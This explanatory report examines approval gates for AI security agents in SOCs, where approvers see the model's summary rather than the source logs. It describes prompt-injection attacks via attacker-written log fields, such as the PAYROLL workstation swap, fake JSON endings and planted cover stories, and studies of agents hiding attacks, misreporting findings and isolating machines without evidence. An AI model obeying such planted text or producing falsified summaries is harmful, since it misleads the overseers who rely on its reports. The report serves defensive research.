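# Human approval of AI security recommendations when the approver sees the model's summary and not the evidence

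## What is an approval gate in security operations, and what does the approver see?

An approval gate is a step in an automated process where an action waits until a person accepts or rejects it. In security operations, the action might be cutting a computer off from the network or disabling an employee's account. The software that proposes the action is increasingly an agent, a program in which a large language model chooses searches to run, reads the results and decides what to do next. The agent investigates a possible attack, writes a short account of what it found and recommends a response. A person reads the account and approves or rejects the recommendation. The gate is meant to let someone responsible for the organisation's systems stop a mistaken action before it runs. How well it works depends heavily on what that person can see, because attackers write part of the evidence the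 agent reads.

### From alert to action

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's systems, investigates alerts and responds to attacks. An alert is a notice that recorded activity matched a detection rule or looked unusual. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) describe the workflow in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*. Sensors on computers and networks send events to a central log system, which in a large company may receive tens to hundreds of billions a day. Hundreds or thousands of detection rules turn some of those events into alerts. Tier 1 analysts sort the alerts, Tier 2 analysts investigate the ones that look serious, and Tier 3 analysts do forensic work and hunt for intruders the rules missed.

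Almost all alerts are false alarms. Ndichu and colleagues cite one large SOC where only about 0.01 per cent of daily alerts were linked to a real attack. Detection rules are deliberately loose because strict rules miss attacks, so analysts spend time investigating false alarms. Saving that time is the main attraction of handing the first investigation to an agent. Google says its triage agent processed more than 5 million alerts in a year and cut a typical 30-minute manual analysis to 60 seconds (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

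An "AI analyst" often looks like a chat window. According to *When AI Agents in the SOC Become the New Insider* (Patel, 2025), it usually consists of a language model connected to the log system, the security software on each computer and the ticketing system, along with tools for running searches or triggering responses and one or more accounts with real permissions.

Suppose a word processor on a laptop in the accounts department starts a command-line program, which word processors seldom do, and a rule raises an alert. Google Cloud's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent* describes how Google's agent would investigate it. By default, the agent first waits five minutes for late events to arrive. It then reads the alert's details and ends the investigation if they point to harmless activity. Otherwise, it looks up the files, network addresses and domains in databases of known threats, checks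 when the organisation first and last saw them, searches for related network traffic, and reconstructs which program started which. It uses the results to plan further searches. It finishes with a verdict (true or false positive), a confidence level and an explanation.

What happens next depends on the product and how the customer has set it up. For the laptop, the agent might report that a document fetched a password-stealing program, and recommend isolating the machine. The recommendation goes to the gate, an analyst approves it, and the security software on the laptop cuts its network connections. The full sequence is alert, queries, retrieved source records, summary, recommendation, approval and action. Source records are the original log entries, files, emails or events as stored, before any model has rewritten them. The analyst becomes involved at the approval step, after the model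 has summarized these records and made its recommendation.

### Containment, closure and the two errors

Isolating the laptop is an example of containment, an action that limits an attack, as is disabling an account or blocking a network address. AWS's *Investigation workflow* places containment after the investigation and before engineers remove the threat and restore normal service. The agent might instead have recommended closure, which ends an investigation by marking the alert harmless or resolved.

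An approval gate should stop two errors. The first is containing a healthy system, so that someone loses a working machine or account because of an attack that never happened. The second is closing the alert for a real attack, which lets the intruder continue while the alert is marked as resolved. The harm from either error depends on the system involved, but the first is easier to discover because the owner of a wrongly isolated laptop will call the help desk, while a wrongly closed alert gives nobody a reason to call.

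Because real attacks are rare, an average accuracy figure can easily hide the second error. In the SOC with one real attack per ten thousand alerts, an agent that closed every alert would be right 99.99 per cent of the time and miss every attack. CrowdStrike's *Agentic AI for the modern SOC* reports that over 98 per cent of triage decisions by the company's Charlotte AI match those of its own expert team. That comparison is useful, but it doesn't show how many of the disagreements were false alarms that the agent escalated and how many were attacks that it dismissed.

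Vendors tend to place the approval gate before containment actions. In the products that Palo Alto Networks' *Manage actions* covers, any action labeled "sensitive", such as isolating a computer or revoking a user's access, needs explicit approval. Customers can add or remove the label. CrowdStrike ships its agent with automatic responses switched off, and customers choose which actions run automatically and which need a person's approval.

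Closing an alert is less likely to need approval. Microsoft documents a Security Alert Triage Agent that resolves alerts it judges false and leaves the incident open for an analyst when it judges the threat real. According to *Announcing Public Preview* (cristinadagamah, 2025), a post on Microsoft's security blog, more than 90 per cent of the emails that employees report as phishing in most organisations turn out to be harmless, and the agent resolves those automatically. The sample workflow in Google Cloud's *Agentic Automation* closes an alert without review when the agent calls it a false positive with high confidence, and sends it to an analyst when confidence is lower. The same sample connects a true positive straight to steps such as "Isolate Host", so a customer who wants a gate there has to add one. With settings like these, an agent can mistake a real attack for a false positive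 and close the alert without an approver seeing it.

### Evidence that the attacker writes

A log faithfully records what happened, including any text that somebody sent. When a visitor requests a web page, the server's log typically keeps the address requested and the User-Agent header, a line in which the browser identifies itself. The visitor's software supplies both and can put any text in them. The record of a failed login contains whatever the person typed as a user name. Intruders also name their own files and write their own emails. Source records are tainted evidence if they contain text or values that an attacker could choose. Most investigations of a real attack will include some, because the SOC is trying to record the attacker's activity.

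Tainted evidence can mislead through ordinary deception, such as an intruder giving a malicious program the name of a well-known backup tool. Human analysts have dealt with such tricks for decades. Language models add a second problem, called indirect prompt injection, in which a model reads material containing hidden instructions and follows them as if they came from its operator. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. One candidate, who has no access to the recruiter's system, hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model does so. In a SOC, the equivalent might be a "user name" that reads like a note from the IT department, saying that the activity is an authorised test and the alert should be closed.

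An analyst who saw that user name in the raw log would take it as strong evidence of an attack, because no legitimate employee would enter a paragraph of instructions as a user name. If the model has summarised it as authorised testing, an analyst who reads only the summary sees nothing unusual.

In May 2026, CISA (2026), the American civilian cyber agency, and five partner agencies released joint guidance on AI agents. According to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*, it calls for human approval to remain in place for high-impact actions. At the DEF CON hacking conference that August, researchers demonstrated an attack they named Ghostjacking, in which text planted in logs and alerts can lead AI agents to take harmful actions. IANS's *'Ghostjacking' Shows How Attackers Can Turn Trusted Data Into AI Commands* (2026) then recommended human approval for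 high-impact infrastructure changes.

Outsiders can leave such text in firewall logs, intrusion alerts, error trackers, mailboxes for reporting phishing, fraud alerts, support tickets and vendors' bulletins, according to Jeff Brown, an adviser quoted by IANS. Text from a blocked attack can still reach the agent. SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* explains that a firewall can log a refused request word for word, and that the agent reads the entry later, when somebody asks it to review the event.

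### One summary behind both judgments

The usual argument for an approval gate is that two judgments are safer than one, because the person may catch the model's errors. This holds only to the extent that the person can be right when the model is wrong, and in the arrangement described so far, both judgments depend on the same text.

```
      source records, partly written by the attacker
                           |
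                  the model reads them
                           |
                   the model summary
                    /             \
      the recommendation      the person's check
                    \             /
              approval, and the action runs
```

The model bases its recommendation to isolate the laptop on its conclusion about the records, and the summary states that same conclusion. The approver checks the recommendation against the summary. If the summary is false, the recommendation will still match it and pass the check.

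A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. The chance that a wrong action runs is

P(wrong action runs) = P(model recommends it) × P(person approves it, given that the model recommends it).

Suppose, for illustration, that the model makes the wrong recommendation in 5 of 100 cases. An analyst who investigates every case from scratch and catches four of the five errors lets one wrong action through. An analyst who reads only the summary can catch only the errors that are visible in it. If this analyst catches one of the five, four wrong actions run. The second analyst may be just as careful and skilled, since approving the isolation of a laptop is sensible when the summary coherently describes a password-stealing program on it.

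An approver can partly judge whether a response is appropriate without checking whether the evidence supports it, so an approval gate is useful even if the approver never opens a source record. Approvers know things that appear in no log, such as that the laptop belongs to the company's own security tester or that the server runs the payroll tonight. They can also see when a response is out of proportion to the problem or when a summary contradicts itself. But they cannot tell from the summary alone whether the log supports it.

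### What current products put on the screen

Most products give the approver some route back to the evidence, though some routes are longer than others. The table draws on documentation from four vendors, including Microsoft's *View and manage actions in the Action center*, which covers the page that lists pending actions; Datadog's *Bits Security Analyst*; and Palo Alto Networks' *Chat with an Agentic Assistant agent*, which covers approvals in the workplace chat program Slack. The Google and Datadog panels and Microsoft's triage card present an investigation, while the other two screens hold an action until somebody approves it.

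| Screen | In view | Behind a link or click | Main buttons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud, investigation panel | Verdict, confidence level, explanation, timeline of steps | The alert's details | View alert, re-run investigation |
| Microsoft, triage card | Verdict, key evidence | The steps the agent took | View agent activity, change classification |
| Microsoft, Action center | Information on the pending action | The investigation page, a search tool for event data | Approve, Reject, Open investigation page, Go hunt |
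| Datadog, side panel | Conclusion, key evidence, next steps, the agent's queries with results | Full queries, the original signal | Archive signal, run workflow, declare incident, suppress rule |
| Palo Alto Networks, in Slack | The agent's messages, tables of up to four rows | Full results of longer tables | Approve, Deny |

The investigation screens all show the model's conclusion first. Datadog puts the most data near it, embedding each query's results beside the agent's analysis of that step. Google Cloud and Microsoft let the analyst follow the agent's steps, which helps locate where an investigation went wrong. But these views mix stored data with the agent's reasoning about it, so the reader has to keep the two apart.

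Google Cloud defines the confidence level as the model's confidence in its own assessment, based on the alert and the data available to the investigation, so it is not an independent check on that assessment. The model may report high confidence even when it has treated a false record as true. In Google's sample workflow, an alert can close without review if the model has high confidence that it is a false positive.

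Some of the buttons affect more than the current case. Datadog offers rule suppression next to the button that archives a signal, and the agent may suggest suppressing a detection rule for activity with particular attributes. An analyst who accepts such a suggestion because of a false summary closes one alert and also silences later ones like it.

Vendors' documentation is good evidence of what an approver can open, but it doesn't show what approvers actually open. Vendors also differ in whether they stress care or speed. Palo Alto Networks warns that an agent's plans and results may contain errors and tells users to review them carefully before going ahead. Microsoft advises customers to approve or reject pending actions as soon as possible so that automated investigations can finish promptly, and adds that they can later undo many of these actions, including device isolation.

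Approvers are furthest from the evidence when they work in chat. Palo Alto Networks' *Agentic Assistant use cases* presents Slack as a way to work with the agents without logging in to the security product. When an agent in Slack proposes a sensitive action, it stops accepting typed messages and displays a green Approve button and a red Deny button, which only the person who started the session can press. Palo Alto Networks notes that Slack replaces any table of five rows or more with a summary and a link, and does not show chat artifacts. In the web console, users can view the data an agent has retrieved, which appears as artifacts in the plan view, by clicking "Plan" and expanding it. An approver who stays in Slack can approve an action without seeing those artifacts.

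## How does the summary come to be false?

A model's summary can be false because an attacker planted text in the evidence that changed what the model wrote, or because the model misread a record, searched too little or filled a gap with a guess. Either way, the approver gets a fluent paragraph that doesn't match the source records. The cause matters because a filter that removes planted instructions won't correct a misread log. Recent experiments suggest that newer models usually ignore direct orders planted in the evidence but sometimes accept planted excuses. They also make serious errors when nobody has planted anything.

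### The PAYROLL example

*Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs*, from the SpiderLabs research team at the security company LevelBlue, demonstrates the effect of planted text in three simple tests (a SIEM is the central log system that a SOC searches). In each test, a consultant put instructions into a field that an outsider can fill, gave the resulting log entry to a language model and asked for a summary. One test used the User-Agent header of a web request, and another used the user name in a failed login to a server. The third used a failed Windows logon, where the planted text shifted the blame to a different computer.

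Windows can write a record, event 4625, when a logon fails, so an attacker can create one without a valid password. The record includes the account name and domain entered, and the name and network address of the workstation the attempt came from. Windows logged all 120 characters entered in each of the account name and domain fields. The consultant had read that user names stop at 20 characters, which would have left little room for instructions. The consultant then used one field to tell the model to report a different workstation and address, and the other to tell it not to mention the change.

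Windows recorded the attempt accurately, including the planted text. The model's summary did not match it:

| Field | Source record | Model summary |
|---|---|---|
| Workstation | LEET | PAYROLL |
| Source address | 127.0.0.1 | 1.3.3.7 |
| Source port | 1337 | 1337 |
| Account name | "Administrator", followed by planted instructions | Administrator |
| Account domain | More planted instructions | None specified |
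| Reason for failure | Unknown user name or bad password | Unknown user name or bad password |

Most of the summary is accurate. The time, port, error codes and authentication method all match the record, so an analyst who spot-checked one of them would be reassured. The model also left the planted text out of the account name and reported that the attempt specified no domain, so the summary omits the best evidence of tampering.

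The model then recommended checking whether somebody intentionally uses the Administrator account from this workstation, reviewing 1.3.3.7 for known malicious activity, and looking for repeated failures that would suggest password guessing. The advice is sensible but concerns the wrong computer. In the consultant's scenario, the attacker wants the analyst to investigate the payroll machine while the attack continues elsewhere.

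The demonstration ended there. In a hypothetical next step, the summary appears at an approval gate with the question "Isolate PAYROLL?" The approver reads that somebody at PAYROLL has been trying to log on as Administrator, and agrees. The security software then disconnects a healthy machine, probably one that people need, and leaves LEET connected. The gate worked in a narrow sense, because the software isolated the machine named in the question, but the model had already introduced the error when it wrote the summary.

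LevelBlue's tests show that this can happen, but not how often. The post gives one response for each log entry. The responses come from three models, whose names LevelBlue removed, running with a two-sentence system prompt and outside any commercial security product. LevelBlue told Microsoft about the long fields before publishing the Windows test, and Microsoft decided the fields didn't need an immediate fix.

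### Why summaries are easier to corrupt than verdicts

Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, measured how often planted text succeeds, and compared summaries with other kinds of output. They generated artificial log entries for common attacks, such as SQL injection (smuggling database commands into a web request) and credential stuffing (trying stolen passwords in bulk). They then added a short text to one attacker-controlled field of each malicious entry. The text took one of four forms:

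- a blunt order to disregard earlier instructions;
- a false claim of authority, such as a note posing as the SOC's administrator;
- an imitation of the formatting that would end the log and introduce a verdict;
- an order made to look like encoded data.

The model had to label each entry, summarise it and recommend a response. It did each task under four levels of defence. With no defence, the entry went straight into the prompt. The next level put tags around each field and warned the model that the contents were untrusted. The other two kept the tags and added either a filter for suspicious phrases or a fixed template for the output. The experiment had 48 conditions, each with 120 malicious entries and 80 harmless ones. For summaries, the researchers counted an attack as successful if the model accepted the planted instruction, left out the attack or ended with a harmless verdict that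 the log contradicted.

Only two of the four forms did much. The table shows the percentage of malicious entries on which they succeeded.

| Task and planted text | No defence | Tags and warning | Tags and filter | Tags and fixed output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label, false authority | 68 | 15 | 22 | 33 |
| Label, imitated formatting | 17 | 17 | 22 | 16 |
| Summary, false authority | 49 | 44 | 35 | 24 |
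| Summary, imitated formatting | 96 | 75 | 27 | 38 |
| Recommendation, false authority | 34 | 11 | 21 | 20 |
| Recommendation, imitated formatting | 39 | 37 | 8 | 10 |

Blunt orders never got a malicious entry labelled harmless, and they corrupted at most 15 per cent of summaries. The fake encoded orders failed everywhere. Those entries also described attacks and carried extra text, yet the model summarised them acceptably every time, so a failure to recognise these attacks can't explain the 96 per cent figure.

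Pandey and Bhujang argue that the summary can be false because writing it involves more choices than labelling. To label an entry, the model chooses from a few words, and an obvious attack signature points strongly to one of them. To summarise it, the model has to choose which facts to include and how confidently to describe them. Planted text can influence any of those choices. The model treats a fake end-of-log marker followed by a verdict as part of the document's structure, and writes a summary to fit.

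This also explains why the false summaries rarely used the word "benign". In the condition with 96 per cent success, the researchers recorded an explicit benign label in 0 per cent of summaries. The model usually left the attack out, described it more mildly or concluded that nobody needed to act. However, the one published example describes an SQL injection attempt as routine traffic "classified as benign", so the count probably excludes some summaries that most readers would include. Even so, software that scans summaries for a benign verdict would miss most of these failures. Approvers have a similar difficulty, because they can question a stated verdict but not an attack that the summary omits.

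The attack success rate, averaged over all tasks and all four forms of text, fell from 26.6 per cent with no defence to 11.8 per cent with fixed output. This average makes the defences look more effective than they are, because it includes two forms that hardly worked, and an attacker would choose one of the others. The filter did somewhat better than the fixed template on summaries attacked with imitated formatting, although the gap is close to the margin of error.

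The study tested only gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, so its percentages are a poor guide to current products. Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*, give some reason to think that the problem was wider than one small model. They tested three production models on 12,847 log entries, of which 2,569 were adversarial, written for purposes such as concealing activity and creating false alarms. Without defences, the attacks succeeded 83.4 per cent of the time on average and 88.2 per cent at worst. Attacks that split the planted text across several log entries, so that a filter checking one entry at a time would find only fragments, succeeded 76.4 per cent of the time. When filters, stricter prompts and output checks were combined, attacks still succeeded 8.4 per cent of the time, or about one attempt in twelve. This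 is a large improvement, but an attacker who can write to a log for free can make more than twelve attempts.

Both studies used prepared log entries, whereas real log systems shorten fields, reformat them and drop some. Pandey and Bhujang note that this could help or hinder an attacker. Seymour, who works at Salesforce, studied a real company's pipeline for *Poisoning the SOC*, a poster at the DEF CON 34 hacking conference. Seymour catalogued the attacker-controlled fields that survive into the production log system and tested whether text in each one reaches the agents and steers them. The outcomes Seymour lists include suppressed detections, decoy investigations like the PAYROLL one, and agents that can't reach any conclusion.

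### Does a fixed output format help?

The wording of the analyst's request can matter as much as the attack. In *The Dark Side of Autonomy*, a talk at Black Hat Asia 2026, Nakajima, an incident responder at the Japanese company NTT DATA, examined agents that do forensic work after a break-in. The agent in these tests used Velociraptor, a tool for collecting evidence from many computers remotely. The attacker already controlled a Windows machine and had created a scheduled task, which runs a program at set times, with planted text in its command line. When the agent used Velociraptor to list the machine's scheduled tasks, the results included the planted text.

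Velociraptor's results reach the model as JSON, a format that uses brackets and quotation marks to show where each piece of data begins and ends. Nakajima's planted text imitated the closing punctuation, so the model treated the rest as instructions instead of data. Many engineers assume that JSON's structure protects against this kind of injection.

Nakajima describes two outcomes that falsify the agent's findings. In "Hide", the agent reports that it found no threat, although the malicious task is in the results. In "Mislead", it reports that a legitimate update task for Microsoft's Edge browser is suspicious, and makes up reasons. At an approval gate, Hide would encourage the approver to close the case on a real attack, and Mislead would encourage them to act against harmless software. In a third outcome, "Exploit", the agent runs commands for the attacker.

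The 800 trials measured only Hide, with 50 trials for each combination of four models and four requests. Request A gave the steps of the task, listed the signs of trouble to look for and required a JSON answer with fixed fields. The other three requests were progressively more casual, and the last asked for a quick look and a one-sentence impression.

| Request | qwen3-235B | gpt-oss-120B | gemini-2.5-flash | gemini-2.5-flash-lite |
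|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: structured | 0% | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| B: concise evaluation | 100% | 34% | 10% | 44% |
| C: brief review | 100% | 96% | 34% | 72% |
| D: casual | 98% | 74% | 0% | 88% |

Changing the request from structured to casual, as a busy analyst might well type it into a chat window, took the attack on qwen3-235B from never working to always working. For gemini-2.5-flash, the casual request was as safe as the structured one. For the other three models, the attack succeeded at least 74 per cent of the time against the casual request.

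Nakajima concludes that structured output reduces the attack's success to roughly zero. Pandey and Bhujang found that imitated formatting still corrupted 38 per cent of summaries when the output had to follow a template. The studies used different models and attacks, which may explain much of the gap, but they also changed and counted different things. Nakajima's request A fixed the format and also told the model what to look for. Request D didn't tell the model what to look for, so the results don't separate the effect of the template from the effect of clearer instructions. Nakajima's planted text also dictated a particular reassuring sentence, and a form with set fields has no obvious place for one. Pandey and Bhujang counted omissions and softened descriptions, which fit easily into a template. In their tests, the planted text led the model to misinterpret the log and then choose the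 template that matched the misinterpretation.

A fixed format is still worth using, because it takes little effort and seems to stop some attacks completely. But a false answer can also fit the format. When Pandey and Bhujang restricted the model to a few permitted labels, false claims of authority succeeded on 33 per cent of entries, compared with 15 per cent when they used only the tags and warning. In the PAYROLL example, a form with a box for the workstation name would accept PAYROLL as readily as LEET.

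Nakajima also recommends that a person check whether the agent's response follows the specified format, whether it contains suspicious commands or operations, and whether its content is within the expected scope. The PAYROLL summary would pass all three checks because it uses the headings an analyst would expect, contains no commands, and stays on the subject of a failed logon. A Hide report would also pass if the model put its false finding in the right fields.

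The checklist makes more sense as a defence against Exploit, where a strange command in the response would reveal the attack. Nakajima acknowledges that restricting the agent's permissions, which blocks Exploit, doesn't stop Hide or Mislead. To detect those two, the reviewer would have to compare the response with the list of scheduled tasks, and none of the three questions requires that. Experiments can test whether reviewers sense that something is wrong without making this comparison.

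### Newer models and cover stories

Most of the models in these studies are from 2024 and 2025. Later models are better at refusing planted commands, at least in some families. In April 2026, *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested eight models as assistants that read cloud logs and fix faults. Llama 3.3 70B, released in 2024, issued the planted command word for word in 86.2 per cent of trials, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 2026, never did. The study measured the commands the models tried to run and did not score their summaries.

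Sonnet 4.6 pointed out the planted text in 71.9 per cent of trials, yet it issued dangerous commands of its own in 19.4 per cent of them. It issued none in 50 trials with harmless logs, which suggests that the planted text influenced how it interpreted the problem even though it refused the order in that text. A summary that warns of suspicious text in the logs may therefore still be wrong in other respects.

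In Shah's tests, Microsoft's commercial filter caught one of the 32 attacks and Google's caught none, although both detected the same text once Shah removed the surrounding log formatting. The most effective texts looked like ordinary repair notes and referred to internal procedures.

The most recent results come from *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, November 2026), which included Google's Gemini 4 and the smaller Gemini 3.1 flash-lite. Canale simulated a large technology company with 35 sources of logs. The model received each alert with up to 25 related events and some background on the people and machines involved. Canale told the model to treat every field as untrusted data and to return a verdict, a confidence level and the identifiers of the events it relied on. A "benign" verdict with high enough confidence closed the alert.

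Canale first planted fixed texts that read like instructions. They caused flash-lite to close one case and Gemini 4 to close none. Canale then used another model as an attacker that could learn. This model wrote text for fields that an intruder legitimately controls, such as a program's file path or the justification for an access request. It saw only the resulting verdict, and tried again if the alert stayed open. Excluding cases that the triage model closed without planted text, the attacker got flash-lite to close 22 per cent on the first attempt and 56 per cent within eight. It got Gemini 4 to close 17 per cent, about four of 24 cases, and three more attempts did not raise that figure.

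The texts that worked were cover stories. One was a claim that a team had authorised the activity for urgent repairs, another made a command look like a routine health check, and others cited a ticket number. Honest employees write similar things in the same fields every day. A warning to treat log fields as data gives no protection here, because the model can treat the story as data and still mistake its claims for facts. The attacker wants the approver to read "this was authorised maintenance". An accurate summary would be "the command line contains a claim of authorisation", and an analyst who read that could telephone the team concerned.

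Malware analysis has the same weakness. *ALIBI* (2026), a study of innocent-sounding stories hidden in malicious files, recommends testing whether models treat such stories as claims. It also points out that an attacker benefits even from partial success. If the model downgrades a file from "malicious" to "suspicious", the file moves down the analyst's queue, and the account the analyst eventually reads may sound less urgent.

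### Errors that need no planted text

Canale's models also made many mistakes without an attacker's help. They removed about 90 per cent of the false alarms they saw, as a SOC would hope. But of the 39 attacks that earlier stages had detected, flash-lite left 17 (44 per cent) with no open alert and Gemini 4 left 12 (31 per cent). The simulation had unusually complete logs, so results might be worse with poorer evidence.

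None of the models' answers cited an event that wasn't in the evidence. The models drew the wrong conclusions from real records, so an approver who checked only whether the cited events existed would have found nothing wrong.

Summaries come to be false partly because of how agents search. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, replayed four days of recorded company activity through a working log system and gave agents 1,247 alerts to investigate, 225 of them from real stages of an attack. They compared five common ways of organising an agent's reasoning, all using GPT-4.1. The best of the five dismissed 40.4 per cent of the attack alerts and the worst 70.2 per cent. The researchers read the transcripts and identified three habits behind these failures.

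The agents treated an empty search as evidence that there was no attack. One common design, which searches repeatedly and uses each result to choose the next step, dismissed 98.6 per cent of attack alerts when its searches returned nothing and 30.3 per cent when at least one returned a record. But a search can return nothing because the agent chose the wrong machine or too short a period, and attackers can influence which records a search returns. The agent might then write "no related activity found" in its summary, which would accurately describe the search even if there had been an attack on the network.

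Asking the agent to check its own work made it less accurate. One design that reviewed its own decisions corrected 16 mistakes but turned 79 correct answers into wrong ones. Another, which wrote itself verification questions, corrected 25 mistakes and introduced 132. In the first design, most of the reversals happened without any new record, so the model was mainly reinterpreting what it had already read. A claim in the summary that the agent has verified its conclusion should therefore carry little weight unless the agent gathered new evidence.

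The agents also did not investigate more thoroughly before dismissing an alert than before escalating one, and four of the five designs retrieved fewer records before a dismissal. Dismissals need the more thorough investigation, since a dismissed alert may get no second look.

Tsegai and colleagues then built a system to correct these habits. One agent investigates and commits to a conclusion, a second challenges it without seeing the first one's reasoning, and a third decides, requiring stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to escalate it. Using the same GPT-4.1, the system missed 3.1 per cent of the attack alerts. It sent 18.4 per cent of all alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5 to 14.0 per cent for the original designs. A large part of the original failure therefore came from how the agents worked rather than from the model's limits. However, almost all the attack alerts came from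 two kinds of website scanning, and the result may not hold for quieter attacks. In a second scenario, the system's only miss came from an overly narrow search that returned just the original alert, after which all three agents agreed on the wrong answer.

Agents can err in the opposite direction when they have the power to act. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 and DeepSeek 3.2 for 40 episodes each on simulated intrusions that began with a phishing email and moved towards data theft. In each episode the agent had 15 steps to search logs, read emails and alerts, isolate computers, block domains and reset user accounts. All four models identified the real threat when they acted. But in 45 to 82.5 per cent of episodes, depending on the model, the agent also contained something it should have left alone. Only 37.5 to 54.2 per cent of containment actions came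 after the agent had fetched trusted evidence about the target.

Every OpenSec scenario includes planted text, so these error rates were not measured on clean evidence. But obeying that text explains only some of the errors. Barnes recorded a violation when an agent used a name or value that appeared only in the planted text. The most effective kind of text, written to resemble normal security material, produced violation rates of 15 to 25 per cent, well below the rates of wrong containment. In a blog post that extends the work to eight models, *frontier security agents lack restraint* (jbarnes850, 2026), Barnes reports that when GPT-5.2 made mistakes, it tended to isolate the computer that an intruder would typically move to next and to block harmless billing and personnel sites, often without looking at any log that mentioned them.

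Barnes suspects that the models are following incident-response routines learned in training. All eight models began with nearly identical steps whatever the scenario, which is consistent with that explanation but doesn't prove it. OpenSec scores actions and ignores written reports, so it doesn't measure false summaries directly. Still, if an agent that behaved this way had to ask for approval, the approver would read its reasons for isolating a computer it had chosen before examining any trusted evidence about that computer.

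In the extended test, Claude Opus 4.6 contained something wrongly in 97.5 per cent of episodes and Sonnet 4.6 in 92.5 per cent, compared with 45 per cent for the older Sonnet 4.5. Yet Sonnet 4.6 also had the best record of checking trusted evidence first, doing so before 72.2 per cent of its actions. So a model can read the relevant log and still isolate the wrong machine. According to the project's leaderboard, OpenSec (2026), responses in these runs were limited to 600 tokens (word fragments), and Opus 4.6 did no extended reasoning before it answered. An agent allowed longer responses or extended reasoning might do better.

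Differences in set-up probably explain why Barnes's agents did too much while those in the two triage studies dismissed too many alerts. Every OpenSec episode contains a real attack, and the prompt lists the containment tools. In the triage studies, the agents had to decide whether each alert deserved attention, and many or most of the alerts were harmless. An approver therefore can't correct for a model's errors by assuming that they always go in the same direction.

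Even when a model correctly recognises an attack, it may misjudge how far the attack got. *SecLog-Bench* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a web request that tries to read a server's password file and is logged with a status code meaning success. The log shows that the request arrived, but confirming that the server ran the command or sent anything back would take records from its operating system and from the network. The researchers gave eight models 216 sets of related records and asked whether each set showed preparation, execution, a result or too little to tell. The best model got 44.44 per cent right, where guessing would get 25 per cent, and some correct answers rested on faulty reasoning. An approver who mistakes an attempt for a theft could disconnect an important server over a request that achieved nothing.

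Report templates can also lead a model to invent facts. Manivannan and Alharthi (2026), in *Agentic Cloud Decoys*, warn that a model with ten fields to fill and evidence for six will fill all ten, and that the four inventions will sound just like the rest. Their system puts only observed fields into the prompt, and they found no untraceable statements in the reports from ten test scenarios, though they did the scoring themselves and had no comparison system. Structured output with compulsory fields leaves less room for an attacker to insert a sentence, but it also makes the model more likely to guess, so the model needs a way to answer "not found".

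Measurements of invented detail in security writing are patchy and come from related tasks. *Beyond the Syntax* (2026) checked detection rules written by language models for network addresses or vulnerability numbers that had no basis in the supplied material. These appeared in 2.81 per cent of rules, and in 12.91 per cent when the prompt included sample exploit code. For summaries, *DeepFaith* (2026) cites work by Kramer and colleagues in which fully automatic incident summaries often left out key details and introduced factual errors.

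Sometimes the model copies a value correctly from the source but describes it wrongly. *CyberThreat-Eval* (2026), a test of models on threat research, includes a case in which the model presented a commit ID, the label of a saved version of some source code, as the fingerprint of a malicious file. Both can be strings of 40 letters and digits. An analyst who searched the source for the string would find it, but would have to read the surrounding text to learn that it had nothing to do with malware.

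## Do people notice when the summary is false?

People often don't notice when the summary is false. Security analysts seem most likely to miss the error when the model makes an attack look harmless, which is also the error nobody else is likely to report. The most relevant evidence comes from a single trial with professional analysts. Participants did worse in a larger experiment with office tasks, but its results are harder to apply to a SOC.

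### False verdicts in a phishing queue

Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested 167 outside security analysts on emails that Microsoft employees had reported as phishing. Each analyst marked 25 emails as malicious or not. One group worked alone. Another saw the verdict of Microsoft's phishing agent on the task screen and could open a file with the agent's reasons. Everyone could open the evidence, which included a screenshot of the email, its raw text, its links and pictures of the linked pages. Pay depended on speed and accuracy, and spotting a malicious email earned four times as many points as clearing a harmless one.

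The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono, who works at Microsoft, created some. For a malicious email posing as a message from Microsoft 365, Bono changed the verdict to harmless and attached the reasons the agent had given for a genuine Microsoft 365 email. Each queue contained one malicious email labelled harmless and one harmless email labelled malicious. Bono had told the analysts who saw the verdicts that about 80 per cent of the agent's malicious verdicts and 95 per cent of its harmless ones were correct.

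The table shows the percentage of emails that analysts judged wrongly.

| Email and agent's verdict | Analysts who saw the verdict | Analysts working alone |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correct verdict | 12 | 18 |
| Harmless, correct verdict | 14 | 35 |
| Harmless, falsely called malicious | 54 | 48 |
| Malicious, falsely called harmless | 46 | 17 |

Only the second and fourth rows show a statistically significant difference. A verdict of "harmless" swayed the analysts whether it was right or wrong, while a verdict of "malicious" made little difference. The false "harmless" verdicts nearly tripled the number of missed attacks, even though the analysts could open the evidence with one click.

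Each analyst judged only one falsely cleared email, so the last row compares about 26 misses among 56 analysts with nine among 52. The order of the emails may also explain part of the gap. The agent put the emails it had flagged at the top of the queue, so the falsely cleared one appeared among harmless emails, whereas the analysts working alone saw theirs in random order.

Bono concludes that the agent should automatically close emails it judges harmless, because analysts tend to agree with those verdicts and gain little from reviewing them. But the analysts caught 54 per cent of the emails the agent wrongly judged harmless, and automatic closure would have caught none. Whether the review is worth the analysts' time depends on how often the agent makes this mistake, which an attacker may be able to influence.

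No published experiment appears to have had SOC analysts approve or reject actions using summaries that an attacker's planted text had falsified. Bono's trial comes closest, but Bono wrote the errors by hand, and participants sorted emails rather than deciding whether to isolate a computer. Errors from a real attack could be harder to catch than Bono's, because an attacker can tailor the false story to the case, or easier, because the planted text remains in the source record for anyone who opens it. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) describes the broader research, on how confidence scores and similar signals affect analysts' decisions, as scant.

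### Automation bias

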